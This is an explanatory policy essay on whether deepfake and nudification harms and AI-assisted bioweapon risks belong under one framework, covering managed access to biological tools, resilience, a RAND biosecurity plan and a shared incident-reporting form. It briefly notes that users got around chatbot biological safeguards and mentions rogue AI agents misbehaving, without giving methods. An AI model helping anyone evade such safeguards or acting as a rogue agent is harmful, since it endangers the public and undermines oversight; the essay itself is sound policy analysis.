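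The secrecy around biological demonstrations is reasonable, but it makes the claims hard to judge. When officials watch a demonstration privately, the public learns mainly that they were alarmed. Outsiders cannot check whether the chatbot's advice was correct or whether a beginner could have carried it out, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives good reason to ask. By contrast, anyone with a photograph can check that deepfakes are easy to make. A regulator responsible for both risks would need open hearings and published figures for deepfakes, but staff with security clearances and confidential files for much of its work on biology.

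Tiered access is a partial compromise. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a study that tested whether AI-altered sequences could evade DNA screening. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS set up tiered access to the study's data and tools, so that qualified researchers can see material the public cannot.

### Sharing some parts and separating others

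The EU's AI Act is the main example of one statute with separate duties. In principle, legislators can change one part and leave the rest alone, but in practice they often vote on unrelated measures together. The nudification ban passed in a package meant mainly to simplify and postpone other duties, so a member who wanted the ban but disliked the delays had one final vote on both.

Another possibility is to share institutions but set separate thresholds. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want countries to coordinate model testing, checks on companies' promises, incident reporting, and oversight of agents and open models, and to help countries with less capacity. Each kind of harm would still get its own response. Most of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly good institutions but were weaker at technical testing, verification and accountability. This is a practical reason to share, because a country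 that struggles to run one testing centre will not be able to run a separate one for each kind of harm. It doesn't help decide where to set the thresholds, which is what people disagree about.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on models and more on society's defences. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, "the most neglected component today". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already proposed a three-step cycle for adapting society to AI and described resilience as the ability to carry it out.

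Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They model their approach on computer security, where defenders dealt with early internet worms by rewarding people who reported flaws, testing software automatically and fixing it faster, without needing to restrict access to the internet. For biology, they suggest better screening of DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for holes in these controls. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They argue that controls on models, by contrast, depend on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat.

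Much of this is prevention, because if a supplier refuses a dangerous order, society has no harm to withstand. That is not a flaw in the proposal, but it makes the proposal less of an alternative to access control than it sounds, since it moves the control from the model to the materials. Their comparison with nuclear weapons supports this move. They think nuclear controls worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A biological attack does have physical bottlenecks, even if the software that helps plan it has none.

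For deepfakes, resilience works best against fraud. A company that always calls back on a known number before it transfers money can defeat a cloned voice even if none of its staff would recognise it as fake. Resilience does less against sexual images, because quick removal and a sensible response from a school can limit the damage but come after classmates have seen the picture.

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise the most serious difficulty with resilience, which is that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Restricting a handful of companies looks easier. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is surely right but could take a long time. Until then, there is a case for modest controls on developers, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not object much to voluntary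 tests before release.

### A separate track for biology

Biosecurity specialists have drawn up plans that leave out deepfakes. In a paper published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello propose "managed access", in which the most dangerous tools go only to users who can show a legitimate need. Their example is a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. It could guide vaccine development, but someone could also use it to design a worse variant.

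Under this scheme, a developer first assigns a tool to one of four risk levels. Only tools at the lowest level should be fully open to everyone. For the other three, users must pass a test of legitimacy that gets stricter as the risk rises.

The developer then decides how much of the tool to hand over. A person with the code and weights has the whole trained model and can change it or pass it on without anyone knowing. A person with the code and training data can rebuild the model if they can afford the computing power. A person who uses the model through the developer's servers gets only its results, so the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Because this is safer, the developer can apply the looser user checks for a lower risk level.

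Some organisations already use affiliation to decide who gets access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure predictor, through its servers, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes and other pathogen data, asks for an institutional email address. Such requirements are easy to administer but could exclude competent scientists who have no institutional affiliation. Carter and Butchello want criteria that let in legitimate users "even under diverse circumstances".

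Server access and monitoring make sense for both deepfakes and bioweapons, but requiring proof of professional need makes sense only for biology. Such managed access is hard to imagine for ordinary image generators, because no institution can confirm that someone's reasons for editing photographs are innocent in the way a university can confirm that someone is a virologist.

The scheme's main weakness is that nobody can recall a tool once it is public. The 57-tool study cited by *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no correlation between a tool's dangerous abilities and how openly its developer shared it, so developers as a group were not holding back the riskier ones. Managed access would mostly affect future tools, and only if developers or their funders agreed to it.

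The RAND Corporation published a wider plan in August 2026. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, is a biologist who earlier built up the US government's capacity to test models for national-security vulnerabilities, as she explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The plan has nine measures, and Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports its conclusion that the risk is potentially catastrophic but manageable. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the plan distinguishes between individuals with few resources, who might fail for lack of information or materials, and states, which could get around such barriers. Others therefore have to persuade a state that the drawbacks of an attack would be too great or the gains too small. Managed access is thus mainly a defence against weaker attackers.

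Other proposals overlap with RAND's. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends, among other things, filters on biological design tools and record checks before DNA synthesis. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for investment in disease surveillance, treatments and ways to trace an attack to its source. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* treats resilience as a way to deter attacks as well as recover from them.

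None of these measures would address fake nudes, and several don't require an AI law. DNA screening can be part of biosecurity policy, where Trump's 2025 order already put it. A government could adopt all the biological measures and still have to decide whether general-purpose models, which can help with both harms, should fall under one set of rules or two.

### One incident form for both harms

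Incident reporting is a good test of how far one framework can cover both harms. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that at most seven of the 24 countries they studied (fewer than 30 per cent) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses, so most governments could still design a system from scratch.

Suppose a country opens one office to take reports of AI misuse, all on the same form. A school reports that a pupil has used an app to make fake nudes of 12 classmates. In the same week, a chatbot developer reports that a user got around its biological safeguards, with no sign that anyone was harmed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had circumvented such safeguards in its models.

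| Field on the form | Fake images at a school | Evaded biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | School, platform or victim | Model developer |
| System involved | Name of the app; the model behind it may be unknown | Exact model and version |
| What failed | Image filter, if there was one | Filter or customer check |
| People harmed | 12 | None known |
| Still happening? | Yes, copies may be spreading | Possibly, on another company's model |
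| Action so far | Removal requests, report to police | Account closed, safeguard repaired |
| Who else should know | Other platforms | Other developers, perhaps DNA suppliers |

Every field in the shared record has a sensible answer in both cases. Sharing the record is also useful because a trick that defeats a model's filter on sexual images may also defeat its filter on biology, and an office that receives both kinds of report might notice.

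The first difficulty is deciding what to report. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, infringement of rights or property loss. The school's case fits this definition, but the developer's does not because it has caused no such consequences yet. Counting every evaded safeguard as an incident would include the biological near miss, but it would also include a very large number of images if another surge like Grok's occurred. The office would have to accept image reports in batches, but would want each serious biological report separately.

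Ranking the reports is no easier. Ranking by the number of people harmed puts the biological near miss last, because it harmed no one, while ranking by the worst possible outcome puts the 12 pupils' case behind every suspicious question about viruses. The pupils also need the images removed within hours, which a reporting office may be unable to do.

A report of possible biological misuse may mean little until someone combines it with others. RAND argues, according to Homeland Security News Wire, that the activity of an attacker who uses several AI models and suppliers may look ambiguous to each company but suspicious to anyone who sees all the records. A central office could combine the records where no single company can, but only if it collected information that identifies users, many of them ordinary researchers. The office needs the names of far fewer people to handle the school's report.

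Both files need protection. The school's report could expose children, and staff should not attach the pictures, which may be illegal to copy. Another user could learn from the developer's report how to get around the safeguard. The office could safely publish monthly totals of image cases for each app, but even a short public description of a biological case might reveal too much.

Some incidents would never reach the form, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. A victim may eventually find a fake image and report it, but a private biology session leaves nobody to report it. CivAI made a related point about rogue AI agents in September 2026, when it explained why incident reporting alone would not stop AI misbehaviour.

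The office could keep a common first page that records the reporter, the model and the failed safeguard, and separate the cases after that. An image report would go immediately to the platform and, if the victim wants, to the police. A biological report would go to a small team with security clearances that can contact other developers and DNA suppliers. Each team would need its own deadlines, staff and secrecy rules, and both could search the first pages for models that appear repeatedly.
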